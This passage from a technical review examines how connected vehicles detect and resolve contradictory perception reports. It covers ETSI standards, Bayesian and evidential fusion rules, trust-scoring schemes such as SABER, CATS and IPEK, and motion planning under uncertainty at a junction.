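The most direct remedy is for senders to report what they can see. ETSI's 2019 proposal had a container in which a sender listed free areas. The 2023 standard replaced it with a perception-region container, which can hold up to 255 regions, according to Lyu and colleagues. A sender can use it to report where its actual perception differs from its sensors' nominal coverage. If R detects that a van is blocking its sensor, it can mark the area behind the van as unseen, so the ego vehicle will not assume the road there is free because R reported no car.

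The container is optional, though, and takes up space in the message. It also helps only when the sender can identify the areas its sensors cannot see. Ansari and colleagues rated false reports of free space as a medium risk under the 2019 proposal, and a dishonest sender can misreport a region just as easily.

Filters could also keep a minimum number of independent views of each object. Ansari and colleagues call for research into the balance between redundancy and channel load. A basic second report of an object is 13 bytes, so repeating 20 objects ten times a second takes about 2.6 KB/s, a small fraction of the 100 KB/s that CAD's maps would need. A second view from another direction would be especially useful, because the same van is unlikely to block both.

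The scoring function from *The Value of Disagreement* also helps, because it gives disputed objects higher scores. But a sender that sees an empty road where A reports a car has no object to score, so it needs a separate rule for when to send its perception region.

### Standards for reporting misbehaviour

ETSI's standards do not yet specify checks for perception messages (CPMs). ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection* (2020) has an annex on these messages, including a model of possible attacks and a list of open issues. In 2021, Ansari and colleagues found checks specified for awareness messages (CAMs) and event warnings (DENMs), but none for CPMs. The January 2026 edition of the reporting standard has modules for Europe's CAM and DENM and for the American BSM, but none for the CPM.

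The standard specifies how a vehicle reports misbehaviour to a central authority, which can revoke the misbehaving sender's certificate. The report must include the suspicious messages so that the authority can check the observation for itself. If two senders contradict each other, the report must include messages from both. If a sender contradicts the ego vehicle's sensors, the report may also need a reference to the sensor readings.

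Vehicles do not send reports in real time or wait for a decision on them. A vehicle may upload its reports through a roadside unit, a mobile network, a charging station or a garage. Reporting can therefore protect other drivers later, but it does not help the ego vehicle at the junction. Under the standard, the manufacturer decides how the vehicle itself reacts to a contradiction.

A module for perception messages would face some problems that matter less for awareness messages. To compare an object report with the object's own awareness message, the receiver has to predict the object's state in one message forward to the time of the other. Ansari and colleagues want the standard to state whether all vehicles must use the same prediction method, because otherwise the authority might not reproduce the contradiction that the vehicle found.

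Contradictory messages may not show who caused the contradiction. If an attacker blinds an honest car's camera and lidar with a laser, the car stops reporting objects that nearby vehicles still detect. Ansari and colleagues warn that a detection system could then classify the blinded car as the misbehaving vehicle.

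## Settling a contradiction

Some contradictions remain after the ego vehicle has allowed for position errors and blocked views. At the junction, A and B place a car about 32 m up the side road, roadside unit R reports the same stretch free, and the ego vehicle cannot see that stretch. The ego vehicle needs to estimate the probability that the car exists. Several rules can do this, and they differ mainly in what the ego vehicle has to know about the senders. Lyu and colleagues note that redundant reports can also make it harder to decide which data to trust.

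### Counting votes

The simplest rule is a majority vote, in which A and B outvote R. It requires no knowledge of the senders' sensors, but it needs enough voters. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rejects minority reports when at least three vehicles see the same objects. With fewer, the system relies on the senders' reputations alone.

A vote also gives every report the same weight, whether the sender has a clear view or a poor one, and whether it reports a car or an empty road.

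### Bayes' rule

The detectors in the earlier probability grid have a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. A sighting is therefore 18 times as likely if the car exists as if it does not (0.9/0.05), while a report of free road is 9.5 times as likely if there is no car as if there is one (0.95/0.1). With these sensors, one sighting outweighs one report of free road.

Bayes' rule starts with the odds before any report, multiplies them by 18 for every independent sighting and divides them by 9.5 for every independent report of free road. With even prior odds, the results at the junction are:

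| Reports | Odds that the car exists | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against R | 1.9 to 1 | 0.65 |
| A and B against R, all independent | 34 to 1 | 0.97 |
| A and B against R, if B only repeats A | 1.9 to 1 | 0.65 |
| A and B against R, with a 50% chance that B only repeats A | 3.4 to 1 | 0.77 |

Even a moderate doubt about B's independence removes most of the gain from the second report.

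The result also depends on the prior. Even odds suit a busy side road. If only one stretch in ten like this one has a car on it, A against R gives a 0.17 probability that a car is there, and adding an independent B raises it to 0.79. The ego vehicle can take a prior from the map or the time of day, but no message field contains a sender's detection and false-alarm rates. The perception quality in a CPM cannot replace these rates, because manufacturers calculate it from their own detectors' confidence.

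### Where majorities fail

A report from one car with a clear view can outweigh reports from several cars with poor views. Suppose A has a clear view and reports a car on the side road, while five cars in a queue catch only glimpses of that road and report nothing there. If each of the five would notice a car only 20% of the time, its failure to report one is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.95. Together the five reduce the odds that a car is there from 18 to 7.6, which still leaves a probability of 0.88. With a majority vote, the ego vehicle would judge the road free by five to one. It would also judge the road free if it used Bayes' rule but wrongly assumed a detection rate of 0.9 for all six cars, since the probability of a car would then be about 0.0002.

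*TruPercept* (Hurl, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) weights each vehicle's vote by how well it can see the object. A vehicle counts the lidar points inside the reported box, and the count sets a visibility value between 0 and 1. If one vehicle with visibility 1 gives an object a score of 0.9 and five with visibility 0.1 give it 0, the weighted average is 0.6, against 0.15 without weights. But a false car in open air contains no lidar points, so every vehicle gets a visibility of 0 and no objection counts. The team therefore added a check for lidar points behind the reported object. If the laser passes through the place where the object should be, the object is false.

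Shared blind spots are harder to detect. If R and a second roadside unit both report the side road free and only A reports a car, treating the three reports as independent gives a 0.17 probability that a car is there. But if one van blocks both units' views, their reports provide no information about whether a car is there, and A's report alone gives 0.95. The ego vehicle can correct for this only if it knows about the van.

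The false-alarm rate of 0.05 accounts for detector errors but not for senders who collude. Suppose there is a 1% chance that A and B belong to a group that reports a car whether or not one exists. Their two sightings are then only about 65 times as likely with a car as without one, instead of 324 times, and the probability of a car after R's report falls from 0.97 to 0.87. Three more matching reports from possible members of the same group would not raise that probability, because a colluding group can send five matching reports as easily as two. The chance of collusion therefore limits how certain the ego vehicle can become, however many such senders it hears from.

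### Dempster's and Yager's rules

A single occupancy probability cannot distinguish a place that no sensor has observed from one where two reliable sources disagree, because both can have a probability of 0.5. Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, distinguishes them by dividing a total weight of 1 among "occupied", "free" and "unknown". *Combined Registration and Fusion of Evidential Occupancy Grid Maps* (2023) treats this distinction as especially important when the data come from different sources.

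Suppose A puts 0.9 on occupied and 0.1 on unknown, while R puts 0.9 on free and 0.1 on unknown. Combining them means multiplying every part of A's weight by every part of R's:

- Occupied with unknown gives 0.09 for occupied.
- Free with unknown gives 0.09 for free.
- Unknown with unknown gives 0.01 for unknown.
- Occupied with free gives 0.81, which is the conflict.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other figures by the remaining 0.19, which gives 0.47 for occupied, 0.47 for free and 0.05 for unknown. Yager's rule adds the conflict to unknown, which gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82.

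In 1979 Zadeh objected that the division in Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when conflict is high. Suppose one sender gives an object a weight of 0.99 for car and 0.01 for motorcycle, and another gives it 0.99 for bicycle and 0.01 for motorcycle. The division raises the weight for motorcycle to 1 because it is the only class both senders consider possible, although neither thought it likely.

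Yager's rule avoids this but has two weaknesses. It classes both disputed and unseen places as unknown, so the ego vehicle has to store the conflict of 0.81 separately to tell them apart. The result also depends on the order in which reports are combined. If the ego vehicle combines A with an equally confident B and then adds R, occupied gets 0.10 and unknown gets 0.89. If it combines A with R and then adds B, occupied gets 0.83 and unknown gets 0.16. Messages arrive in no particular order, so a system that uses Yager's rule has to combine them in a set order.

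Dempster's rule leaves A against R undecided where Bayes' rule gives 0.65 because the inputs differ, not because Dempster's rule is more cautious. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) matches the two by requiring each single observation to give the same probability under both rules once the unknown weight is split equally between occupied and free. A sighting with the detection rates above then puts 0.89 on occupied, and a report of free road puts 0.81 on free. With these weights, Dempster's rule also gives 0.65 for A against R. With an independent B, it gives 0.95 and Bayes' rule gives 0.97.

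Berlenko and Krinkin compared Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule on maps that robots build from lidar, in simulation and on recordings from two indoor sites. Depending on the sensor settings, the edges of obstacles were 12% sharper with Dempster's rule or 22% sharper with Bayes' rule. With matched settings, accuracy differed by only 0.001 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly in favor of Bayes' rule. Another way of matching the inputs reversed the order, and a path planner performed the same with either map. This is good evidence that the choice of rule matters less than the accuracy of each report's weight. However, the study did not include partners that sent deliberately false or copied reports, and it did not test whether recording what is unknown leads to better decisions.

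### Subjective logic

Subjective logic can also account for how far the ego vehicle trusts a sender. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability in the absence of evidence. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) converts an opinion to a probability of b + a·u. An opinion also corresponds to an amount of evidence. With the paper's usual setting, the evidence in favour is 2b/u, so A's belief of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1 corresponds to 18 observations of a car.

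*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the formula for discounting a source. If the ego vehicle trusts R with belief b_R, disbelief d_R and uncertainty u_R, R's opinion (b, d, u) becomes

(b_R·b, b_R·d, d_R + u_R + b_R·u).

Distrust of a source adds uncertainty to its report without creating belief in the opposite, so a known liar's report of free road is no evidence that a car is there. Suppose the ego vehicle's trust in R is 0.5 belief, 0.2 disbelief and 0.3 uncertainty. With that trust applied, R's disbelief of 0.9 falls to 0.45, and the uncertainty rises to 0.55.

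The designer then has to choose how to merge the opinions. *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* proposes adding up the evidence, as an alternative to Dempster's rule. For A against an undiscounted R, this gives 18 observations each way, or a probability of 0.5 with even base rates. With R discounted as above, the probability is 0.88. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019), which judges data from roadside units, assigns the cumulative rule to independent evidence and an averaging rule to dependent evidence. If B only repeats A, averaging correctly leaves their joint evidence at 18 observations. The ego vehicle still has to determine whether the evidence is independent.

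If B is independent, there are 36 observations for a car and 18 against at the junction. The cumulative rule then gives a probability of only 0.66, while the Bayesian calculation gives 0.97. The rule comes from the statistics of proportions, such as how often a loaded die shows red, so two opinions for and one equally strong opinion against give about two thirds. But the car is either there or not, so two independent sightings should count for more.

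An opinion with zero uncertainty corresponds to infinite evidence. Van der Heijden and his colleagues corrected an earlier version of the cumulative rule that divided by zero in some of these cases. Under their correction, one such opinion overrides every opinion with any uncertainty. An attacker could therefore win any dispute with less certain senders by claiming certainty, unless the ego vehicle discounts each sender at least slightly.

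*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) applies subjective logic to intelligent transport to give vehicles reliability information for all the data they exchange. The trust values have to come from the senders' past reports.

### Trust scores and the single lie

A common trust score is the mean of a beta distribution, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), where r counts a sender's correct reports and s its false ones. A sender without a record starts at 0.5. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) scores senders and tracked objects separately. The sender's score helps find the source of false data, while the object's score can keep the ego vehicle from acting on a normally reliable sender's doubtful report of a car.

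With one score per sender, correct reports about harmless objects can outweigh false reports about a dangerous one. If an attacker sends ten messages that each report ten cars correctly and hide an eleventh, it has 100 correct reports and 10 false ones, and its score is 0.90. A score for the hidden car alone would be 0.08.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, propose a remedy called SABER. It runs MATE for a general score and adds a second level that works in four steps:

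1. For every pair of sender and object, it keeps a running sum of contradictions. If 5% of honest reports normally conflict with the others and the designer wants to detect a rate of 50%, each contradiction adds 2.3 to the sum and each agreement subtracts 0.64, with a minimum of zero. Occasional errors fade, and persistent ones accumulate.
2. When the sum passes a threshold, the pair gets its own beta score. SABER applies contradictions from the recent past at once, so the score does not have to wait for new ones.
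3. It checks the sender only against other senders. If q is their combined trust that the object exists, a contradiction has a weight proportional to |2q − 1|, which is zero when the others are undecided.
4. The sender's lowest pair score sets an upper limit on its overall trust.

The team tested this on OPV2V, a simulated data set, with three to five vehicles in each scene, one of them an attacker. Each of the 688 cases had ten honest frames followed by ten frames of attack. When vehicles exchanged object lists and the attacker lied about one object, the results at the end of the attack were:

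| Attack | Attackers flagged by MATE | Honest vehicles flagged by MATE | Attackers flagged by SABER | Honest vehicles flagged by SABER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hides a real car | 97.2% | 14.5% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Invents a car | 11.4% | 10.1% | 100% | 5.6% |

MATE does badly on invented cars partly because it counts the attacker's own reports as evidence that the car exists. SABER needs to exclude the sender it is assessing from the evidence. When the team included that sender's reports, SABER's detection at the same threshold fell to 5.5% for hidden cars and to zero for invented ones. Making MATE's penalties four times as strong raised its detection of invented cars only to 36%, and it then flagged 32% of honest vehicles.

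SABER's false alarm rate is low for this field but high for use in traffic. Before the attacks began, it wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 1.5% of vehicles. If one vehicle in 1,000 were an attacker, there would be about 6 to 15 false flags for every correct one. Liu and colleagues warn that false alarms could suppress useful observations.

Detection speed is another limit. SABER flagged 1% of attackers after they had invented a car for five frames, 27% after seven and all of them after ten. At the European reporting rate for a car driving at a steady 50 km/h, ten reports take about three of the ego vehicle's 4.3 seconds. An attacker who switches targets every few frames spreads the contradictions over several pairs and may escape detection.

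The tests also favoured the defence, because at least two honest vehicles could see each place where an attacker invented a car. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two conflicting reports can remain ambiguous when there is only one honest observer, as with A against R. They also excluded attackers who falsely declare that an object lies outside their field of view.

SABER would raise more false alarms under real message rules than it did in simulation. It counts an omission whenever a message leaves out an object whose location the sender declares visible. The European default rules let an honest sender leave a steadily moving car out of many messages, so the ego vehicle would first have to fill the gaps from earlier reports. SABER also matches a report to a tracked object only if their boxes overlap by at least 30% of their combined area. For a car 1.8 m wide, a sideways error of 1 m fails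 this test. The experiments did not vary positioning error.

### Vehicles that rate each other

SABER uses what one group of vehicles exchanges over a few seconds. In Hurl and colleagues' simulated city traffic, vehicles stayed in contact for only about 15 seconds on average, too short for each car to gain much experience of the others. CATS therefore pools the experience of many vehicles through a central authority.

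A receiving vehicle compares each message with its own sensor data. If they agree, it sends the authority an upvote for the sender, and if they clearly conflict, a downvote. If it cannot see the place, it does not vote. The authority puts every vehicle in one of three states:

| State | How others treat its messages |
| --- | --- |
| Trusted | They use its data for driving |
| Untrusted | They only check its data, which lets it earn upvotes |
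| Banned | The authority revokes its certificates, so it cannot take part |

The untrusted state lets the authority react quickly to a few downvotes, but a ban needs stronger evidence. The authority divides time into windows, which last 20 seconds in the experiments. It gives a vehicle a yellow flag for the first window with a downvote and bans the vehicle if another downvote comes in a later window while the flag is still valid, so a single misreading cannot cause a ban.

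Limits on voting discourage collusion. A vehicle can downvote only one other vehicle in a set period, and can vote for the same vehicle only about once a week. Two colluding cars can still get an honest one banned, but they must then wait longer to downvote again than the banned car must wait to return. The waiting periods grow after repeated downvotes or bans.

Asavisanu and colleagues simulated 700 seconds of rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, with more than 27,000 vehicles at any moment. Between 0.2% and 20% of the vehicles misbehaved, some because their sensors were permanently bad and others by alternating between true and false data. On average, CATS let through 230 times fewer bad messages than the best alternative but blocked about 4.2 times as many good ones. In a Boston comparison, it blocked 0.7% of good messages when 5% of vehicles misbehaved, and 2.8% when 20% did. The simulation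 left out packet loss.

The authority banned a misbehaving vehicle in less than 58 seconds on average. This protects later traffic, but it is too slow to settle a new lie at the junction within 4.3 seconds. Reputation also depends on votes about places that the voters can see. If a hacked R reports everything in the open correctly and lies only about the side road, it collects upvotes until somebody enters the side road and finds the car.

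The team also calculated how often CATS would cause a wrong driving decision. If a vehicle requires at least two trusted neighbours before it uses shared data, the data are available 95% of the time and the probability of a wrong decision is about 3 in 100 trillion. Accepting a single neighbour raises availability to 99.99% and the probability of a wrong decision to about 2 in 100 million. These figures use the failure rates of components such as lidar and software and treat the vehicles' failures as independent. They leave out attackers and shared blind spots, so they are of little use for judging the case of R and a second unit behind the same van.

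### Weighting lies by what is at stake

A liar can also build up trust with correct reports about trivial events and then lie about a serious one. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) addresses this for warnings about events such as accidents and road closures. A witness who finds a warning correct raises the sender's trust T to T + (1 − T)α, and one who finds it false lowers it to (1 − β)T. Both rates grow with the severity of the event and the importance of the location, but β grows faster. For a critical event at a critical place, α is 0.135 and β is 0.668. A sender with a trust of 0.8 that lies once about such an event drops to 0.27 and then needs 43 correct reports about trivial events to recover.

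Witnesses send their trust values to a central authority. The authority takes the median opinion of each vehicle and reduces the credibility of any witness that regularly deviates from it. It then merges the opinions with Yager's rule, starting with the most trusted witness so that the order is fixed. If a vehicle's trust stays below 0.39 for three consecutive 50-second rounds, the authority revokes its right to take part.

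In a simulated city grid with 150 vehicles, up to a quarter of them attackers, IPEK revoked between 0.9% and 15.5% of honest vehicles, depending on the attack. The ordinary beta score, with its threshold set on the same reference attack, revoked 7.8% to 49.7%. IPEK took longer to remove an attacker, averaging 178 to 445 seconds against 126 to 207 seconds for the beta score, which gives the attacker more time to send false data.

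IPEK fails when colluding attackers who lie about both events and other vehicles make up more than about a third of the traffic, because they can then form the majority of a particular vehicle's witnesses. The median then reflects their false reports, the credibility check penalizes honest witnesses, and the authority revokes honest vehicles while attackers stay. When 33% to 36% of vehicles were attackers, the authority revoked 53% of the honest ones on average, and above 44% it revoked nearly all of them. The other methods failed in the same range. If attackers lied only about events and rated other vehicles honestly, IPEK still worked well when 40% of vehicles were attackers.

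The experiments are also the best test of Yager's rule against Dempster's when some senders lie. With a quarter of the vehicles lying about severe events, Dempster's rule revoked 1.0% of honest vehicles and Yager's 7.8%, and both caught nearly nine in ten attackers. However, in 12 of 120 runs with a nominal share of attackers of up to 30%, Dempster's rule left attackers with better scores than honest vehicles, compared with one run for Yager's rule. Once Dempster's rule has put all the weight on "risky", no later evidence can change it, whereas Yager's rule turns contrary evidence into doubt, so trust can recover. Abasıkeleş-Turgut chose Yager's rule for this reason.

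### Newcomers and changing names

When a vehicle first appears in a trust system, the receiver has no record of its behavior. IPEK gives a newcomer a weight of 1 on unknown, which converts to a trust of 0.5. This is above the revocation threshold, so the newcomer can take part, but the authority gives the newcomer's opinions of other vehicles only half weight. A lower starting value would make receivers ignore honest new cars, and a higher one would reward attackers for appearing under new names.

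A vehicle that changes its pseudonym loses its reputation, good or bad, and is treated as new. IPEK avoids this problem by assuming that each vehicle has a single permanent identity. SABER needs an unbroken record of each sender's reports about each object, and a European sender breaks that record when it changes its pseudonym and its object identifiers at the same time.

CATS has the most practical way to preserve trust when a vehicle changes its pseudonym. The authority stores each vehicle's score under its real identity and writes its trust state into the short-lived certificates that the vehicle uses to sign messages. After a pseudonym change, the new certificate still shows whether the vehicle is trusted, and receivers can check this in under 10 milliseconds without contacting the authority. Since the certificate contains only a trust state, not an exact score, it gives an eavesdropper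 little help in linking the old pseudonym to the new one.

This arrangement moves the privacy risk to the authority, which can link every pseudonym to a vehicle. Asavisanu and colleagues acknowledge the danger that someone could break into the authority or that the authority could collect data itself. An honest vehicle that has lost all its reputation needs about a week of normal driving to earn it back through upvotes, unless its owner takes it to an approved inspection station.

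## Driving when a contradiction remains

Trust systems take seconds or even minutes to identify a bad sender, but the ego vehicle will reach the junction in 4.3 seconds, so its planner has to choose a speed while R still contradicts A and B about the car on the side road.

### How long the ego vehicle can wait

Suppose the ego vehicle needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s². At 50 km/h it covers 6.9 m while reacting and 32.2 m while braking, so it needs about 39 m to stop. From 60 m away, it can drive another 21 m before it has to decide. That takes 1.5 seconds, or fifteen message periods of 100 milliseconds.

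The ego vehicle may get only one or two new reports from each sender in the fifteen periods before the deadline. Under ETSI's default rules, a sender reports a car moving at a steady 5 m/s only about every 0.9 seconds. A sender may also describe its sensors only once a second, as Todisco and colleagues assume, and R's report of free road depends on that description. If a van blocks R's view, R's new messages will contain the same mistake.

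The ego vehicle can gain time by slowing down before it knows the answer:

| Approach | Time before it must start to stop |
| --- | --- |
| Hold 50 km/h, then brake at 3 m/s² | 1.5 s |
| Hold 50 km/h, then brake at 6 m/s² | 2.7 s |
| Slow at 1 m/s² from the start, then brake at 3 m/s² | 2.7 s |

Easing off gains as much time as being prepared to brake twice as hard. After 2.7 seconds the ego vehicle is still travelling at 40 km/h. If the road then turns out to be free and the vehicle speeds up again at the rate it slowed down, it has lost only about half a second.

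The contradiction matters only if the disputed car would change the ego vehicle's plan. At 5 m/s, a car 32 m up the side road needs 6.4 seconds to reach the junction, and the ego vehicle will have passed by then. At 30 km/h, it needs 3.8 seconds and arrives half a second before the ego vehicle. Without a reported speed, the ego vehicle has to estimate it from two positions. If the positions are measured 0.9 seconds apart and each has a standard deviation of 1 m, the estimated speed has a standard deviation of 1.6 m/s, which is barely precise enough to tell the two cases apart.

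### Unknown space, a probability, or the vehicle's own sensors

The most cautious option is to mark the disputed stretch of road as unknown and plan as if a car might come out of it. A false report can then slow the ego vehicle but cannot make it treat an occupied road as free. However, a single sender can turn any free stretch into an unknown one.

A planner can also use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a collision to a small value ε. If the error in another car's position has a standard deviation σ in the direction of the ego vehicle, the planner keeps an extra distance of z × σ from that car, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 0.001, z is 3.09.

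This covers doubt about where a car is, but a contradiction raises doubt about whether it exists. If the car exists with probability p, the planner can allow a risk of ε/p in the case where it does. With σ = 1 m and ε = 0.001, the extra distance is:

| Probability that the car exists | Extra distance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.1 m |
| 0.65 (A against R, even prior odds) | 3.0 m |
| 0.17 (A against R, if one such stretch in ten has a car) | 2.5 m |
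| 0.01 | 1.3 m |

The ego vehicle needs to leave almost as much room for a car that might not exist as for one that certainly does. Overconfidence about a car's position is far more dangerous than doubt about its existence. If the ego vehicle counts ten copies of one report as independent, it assumes a position σ of 0.32 m and keeps 1.0 m of extra distance when it needs 3.1 m.

The third option is to discard the disputed reports and rely on the vehicle's own sensors. This is safe only if the planner treats areas outside the sensors' view as unknown. If it treats an empty object list as an empty road, discarding A's and B's reports has the same effect as believing R.

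The ego vehicle may also see the other car too late. Suppose the corner of a building stands 8 m to the side of the ego vehicle's path and 5 m before the middle of the side road. The ego vehicle then sees a car 32 m up that road only when it is itself 6.7 m from the middle of the road. To stop within 6.7 m, it would have to approach at no more than 18 km/h. Drivers on a priority road normally go faster because they rely on side-road traffic to wait, and an automated car could do the same. But if A and B report that the other car is not slowing down, the ego vehicle can no longer rely on that car to wait.

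### Braking for a ghost or ignoring a real car

Let B be the cost of braking, C the cost of a collision, and q the chance that ignoring a real car ends in a collision. Braking is worthwhile if

p × q × C > B.

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a gentle, unnecessary slowdown and q is 0.1, the ego vehicle should slow down whenever p is above 1%. All the probabilities calculated for A against R are well above that. If the vehicle waits until it has to brake hard, B is larger because a following car may run into it. If B is ten times as large, the threshold rises to 10%. These ratios are only illustrative, but they support slowing down early and gently rather than waiting for certainty.

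A low threshold is practical only if ghosts are rare. In the highway simulations by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, poor sensors and poor satellite positions left about four ghosts in every 50 m band of road. A car that slowed for each one would make little progress, and its driver would probably switch the system off.

An attacker can also exploit this caution. If every contradiction leads to a stop, one false report is enough to stop a car, even if no vehicle believes it. A stationary car in a fast lane is itself a hazard, so the response should depend on where the vehicle is. At the junction, the ego vehicle can slow down until its own sensors see the side road, then drive on if it is empty. On a motorway, it can ease off, leave more room, and brake fully only for objects that its own sensors or several independent senders confirm. Recording the false report helps lower the sender's trust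 score, but only after the attack has worked once.

### The Ohio State study

*Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025) is the most complete test of the whole chain, from merging data to driving. The Ohio State University study, conducted with funding from the US Department of Transportation, combined a fusion method, trust scores and a planner with chance constraints.

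Their fusion method groups overlapping boxes from different cars and merges them by inverse-variance weighting. It takes the direction from the most confident box, because lidar detectors often confuse a car's front with its back, and averaging two opposite directions could put the car sideways across the road. It then draws an ellipse around each merged box to show its uncertainty, and discards the object if more than 40% of the ellipse lies outside the box. They tested this on the V2V4Real recordings:

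| Method | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 | AP@0.7 within 30 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sharing | 48.2 | 32.2 | 51.7 |
| Merging weighted by detector confidence | 69.0 | 38.5 | 45.8 |
| Merging weighted by inverse variance | 69.8 | 39.0 | 46.4 |
| The same, with uncertain objects discarded | 70.2 | 39.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with the other car's data one frame old | 63.3 | 33.9 | 43.1 |

Redmill and Srinivasan report improvements of 27.4% and 48.6% over the benchmark's standard late fusion. Part of the gain comes from a better detector, which scored 48.2 without sharing, against 39.8 for the benchmark's. Weighting by uncertainty instead of confidence added less than one point. Within 30 m, where a planner most needs accurate positions, the car did better at the strict setting without shared data than with it. One frame of delay removed most of the overall gain at that setting.

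Discarding uncertain objects improves these scores but is risky, because the planner then leaves no room for a car that is really there but whose position is uncertain. The stated uncertainties also differed from the actual errors, on one horizontal axis by an average of 47% before calibration and 34% after it.

Every car also sends an outline of the road it sees as free, for use in the trust scores. The ego vehicle compares these outlines with the reported objects, first between pairs of senders and then against its own sensors. Each sender starts with a score of 0.7. The ego vehicle multiplies the score by a factor below 1 when it finds an inconsistency and divides it by the same factor when the data are consistent, up to a limit of 0.9. A moving average smooths the changes. The ego vehicle permanently excludes any sender whose score falls below 0.5.

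In a simulated T-junction, an attacker hidden from all the other cars reported a nonexistent car behind a real one. The ego vehicle first detected an inconsistency about 6.3 seconds into the run and excluded the attacker at about 7 seconds. The 0.7-second delay would fit within the 1.5 seconds available at the junction if an honest car saw the disputed location early enough. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the attacker's score recovered for a while because the real car blocked the honest car's view. Honest cars also sometimes came under suspicion, which Redmill and Srinivasan attribute to detector errors in dense traffic.

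The trust rule has a serious weakness at the junction. If one car reports an object where another reports free road, the ego vehicle lowers the score of the car that reported the object. This works against invented cars, which Redmill and Srinivasan designed the rule to counter. But the car that A and B report lies in the area that R reports as free, so A and B would lose trust. If a van blocks R's view, the ego vehicle could exclude two honest senders within about a second and then drive on as if the road were empty. Redmill and Srinivasan say that detecting hidden cars would take at least two honest vehicles with overlapping views. A and B meet that condition, but the rule would have to weigh their agreement against R's report.

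In another test, one sender had a constant error in its own position and heading. The ego vehicle usually missed errors below 0.4 m and 10 degrees. When the position was off by slightly more than 0.4 m, only a comparison with the ego vehicle's own sensors revealed the error. With one honest and one faulty sender, comparing the areas they reported as free was often inconclusive. The highway simulations assumed a standard deviation of 2 m for satellite positions, much larger than 0.4 m, so a check this sensitive would flag many honest cars unless the ego vehicle corrected their positions first.

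### The planner and its four scenarios

The planner predicts two or three seconds ahead and chooses the steering and acceleration that keep the car closest to its reference path. It carries out the first 0.05 seconds of the plan and then plans again. It surrounds each vehicle with an ellipse and adds the extra distance that the chance constraint requires.

The total permitted risk over the prediction is 10%. The planner divides this among the relevant vehicles and gives most of each share to the moments around the closest approach, with at least 0.1% for each step. It applies the uncertainty only when the two cars would be within three car lengths, or about 14 m, because the extra distance would otherwise push the car off its path too early. A 10% risk would be far too high on a real road, but the actual risk should be lower because the mathematical simplification overstates it. If no plan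 satisfies all the constraints, the car brakes along its current path until one does, and it may come to a complete stop.

Redmill and Srinivasan tested the planner in the driving simulator CARLA:

| Scenario | Average distance from reference path | Largest distance | Steps with a valid plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left turn, own sensors only, oncoming car behaves normally | 0.66 m | 3.28 m | 98.40% |
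| The same, oncoming car swerves towards the ego vehicle | 0.74 m | 3.69 m | 98.25% |
| Left turn, two connected cars report a hidden moving car | 0.39 m | 1.32 m | 100% |
| Right turn, one connected car reports a hidden stopped car near the junction | 0.58 m | 2.82 m | 100% |
| The same, stopped car about two car lengths from the junction | 0.69 m | 2.87 m | 100% |

The ego vehicle avoided a collision in every scenario. The last scenario repeated the right turn with an attacker who reported a nonexistent car ahead of the real stopped one. The attacker's score rose at first because no other connected car was in range to contradict the report. The score fell once a second connected car came into range, and the ego vehicle excluded the attacker before reaching the junction. The ego vehicle then drove round the real car, as it had without the attacker.

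This is good evidence that the parts work together, but weak evidence about how they handle unresolved contradictions. In the one scenario with a false report, the ego vehicle resolved the contradiction before it had to act, and no scenario included a real car whose existence was disputed. The planner either lists an object or does not, so it gives a disputed car full clearance or none. The team also did not run the same scenarios with a planner that ignores uncertainty, so the results do not show how much the chance constraints contributed.

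The oncoming car swerved by no more than 0.6 m, because larger swerves more often left the planner without a valid plan. The simulation also assumed synchronised messages, exact knowledge of the ego vehicle's position and a single predicted path for every other vehicle. Speeds were at most 36 km/h. Braking gently to a stop from 50 km/h takes 4.6 seconds, so a planner that looks only two or three seconds ahead would detect the conflict at the junction too late to stop gently.

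### Plans that conflict with each other or with the driving

If the car on the side road has a radio, it can also announce what it intends to do, which narrows the range of movements the ego vehicle has to allow for. Suppose the ego vehicle knows only the car's present position and speed, and allows for acceleration of up to 3 m/s². After 4.3 seconds, the car could be 28 m farther along than at constant speed. If the car has announced that it will stay within 0.5 m/s of its present speed, the difference is at most 2.2 m.

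Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, in *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, tested two ways of encoding such a promise on highways in Michigan. One message gives limits on speed and acceleration for the next few seconds and takes 51 bytes. The other lists the stretches of road that the car will occupy at a series of future times and took 431 to 1,231 bytes. One car sent messages ten times a second while driving past a parked receiver. The share of messages that arrived fell with distance, much faster for the longer messages. Messages of every size got through less often on the urban highway than on the rural one.

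They then simulated a car waiting on a slip road to merge ahead of another car travelling at 48 km/h. Knowing the other car's intentions gave the waiting car a considerably longer period in which it could be sure of merging without a conflict. This benefit hardly changed when only 40% of the intent messages arrived, because each message covers ten seconds, but it fell sharply below 40%. However, the simulated driver kept within the limits announced in the messages, since those limits came from recordings of a human driver holding a steady speed.

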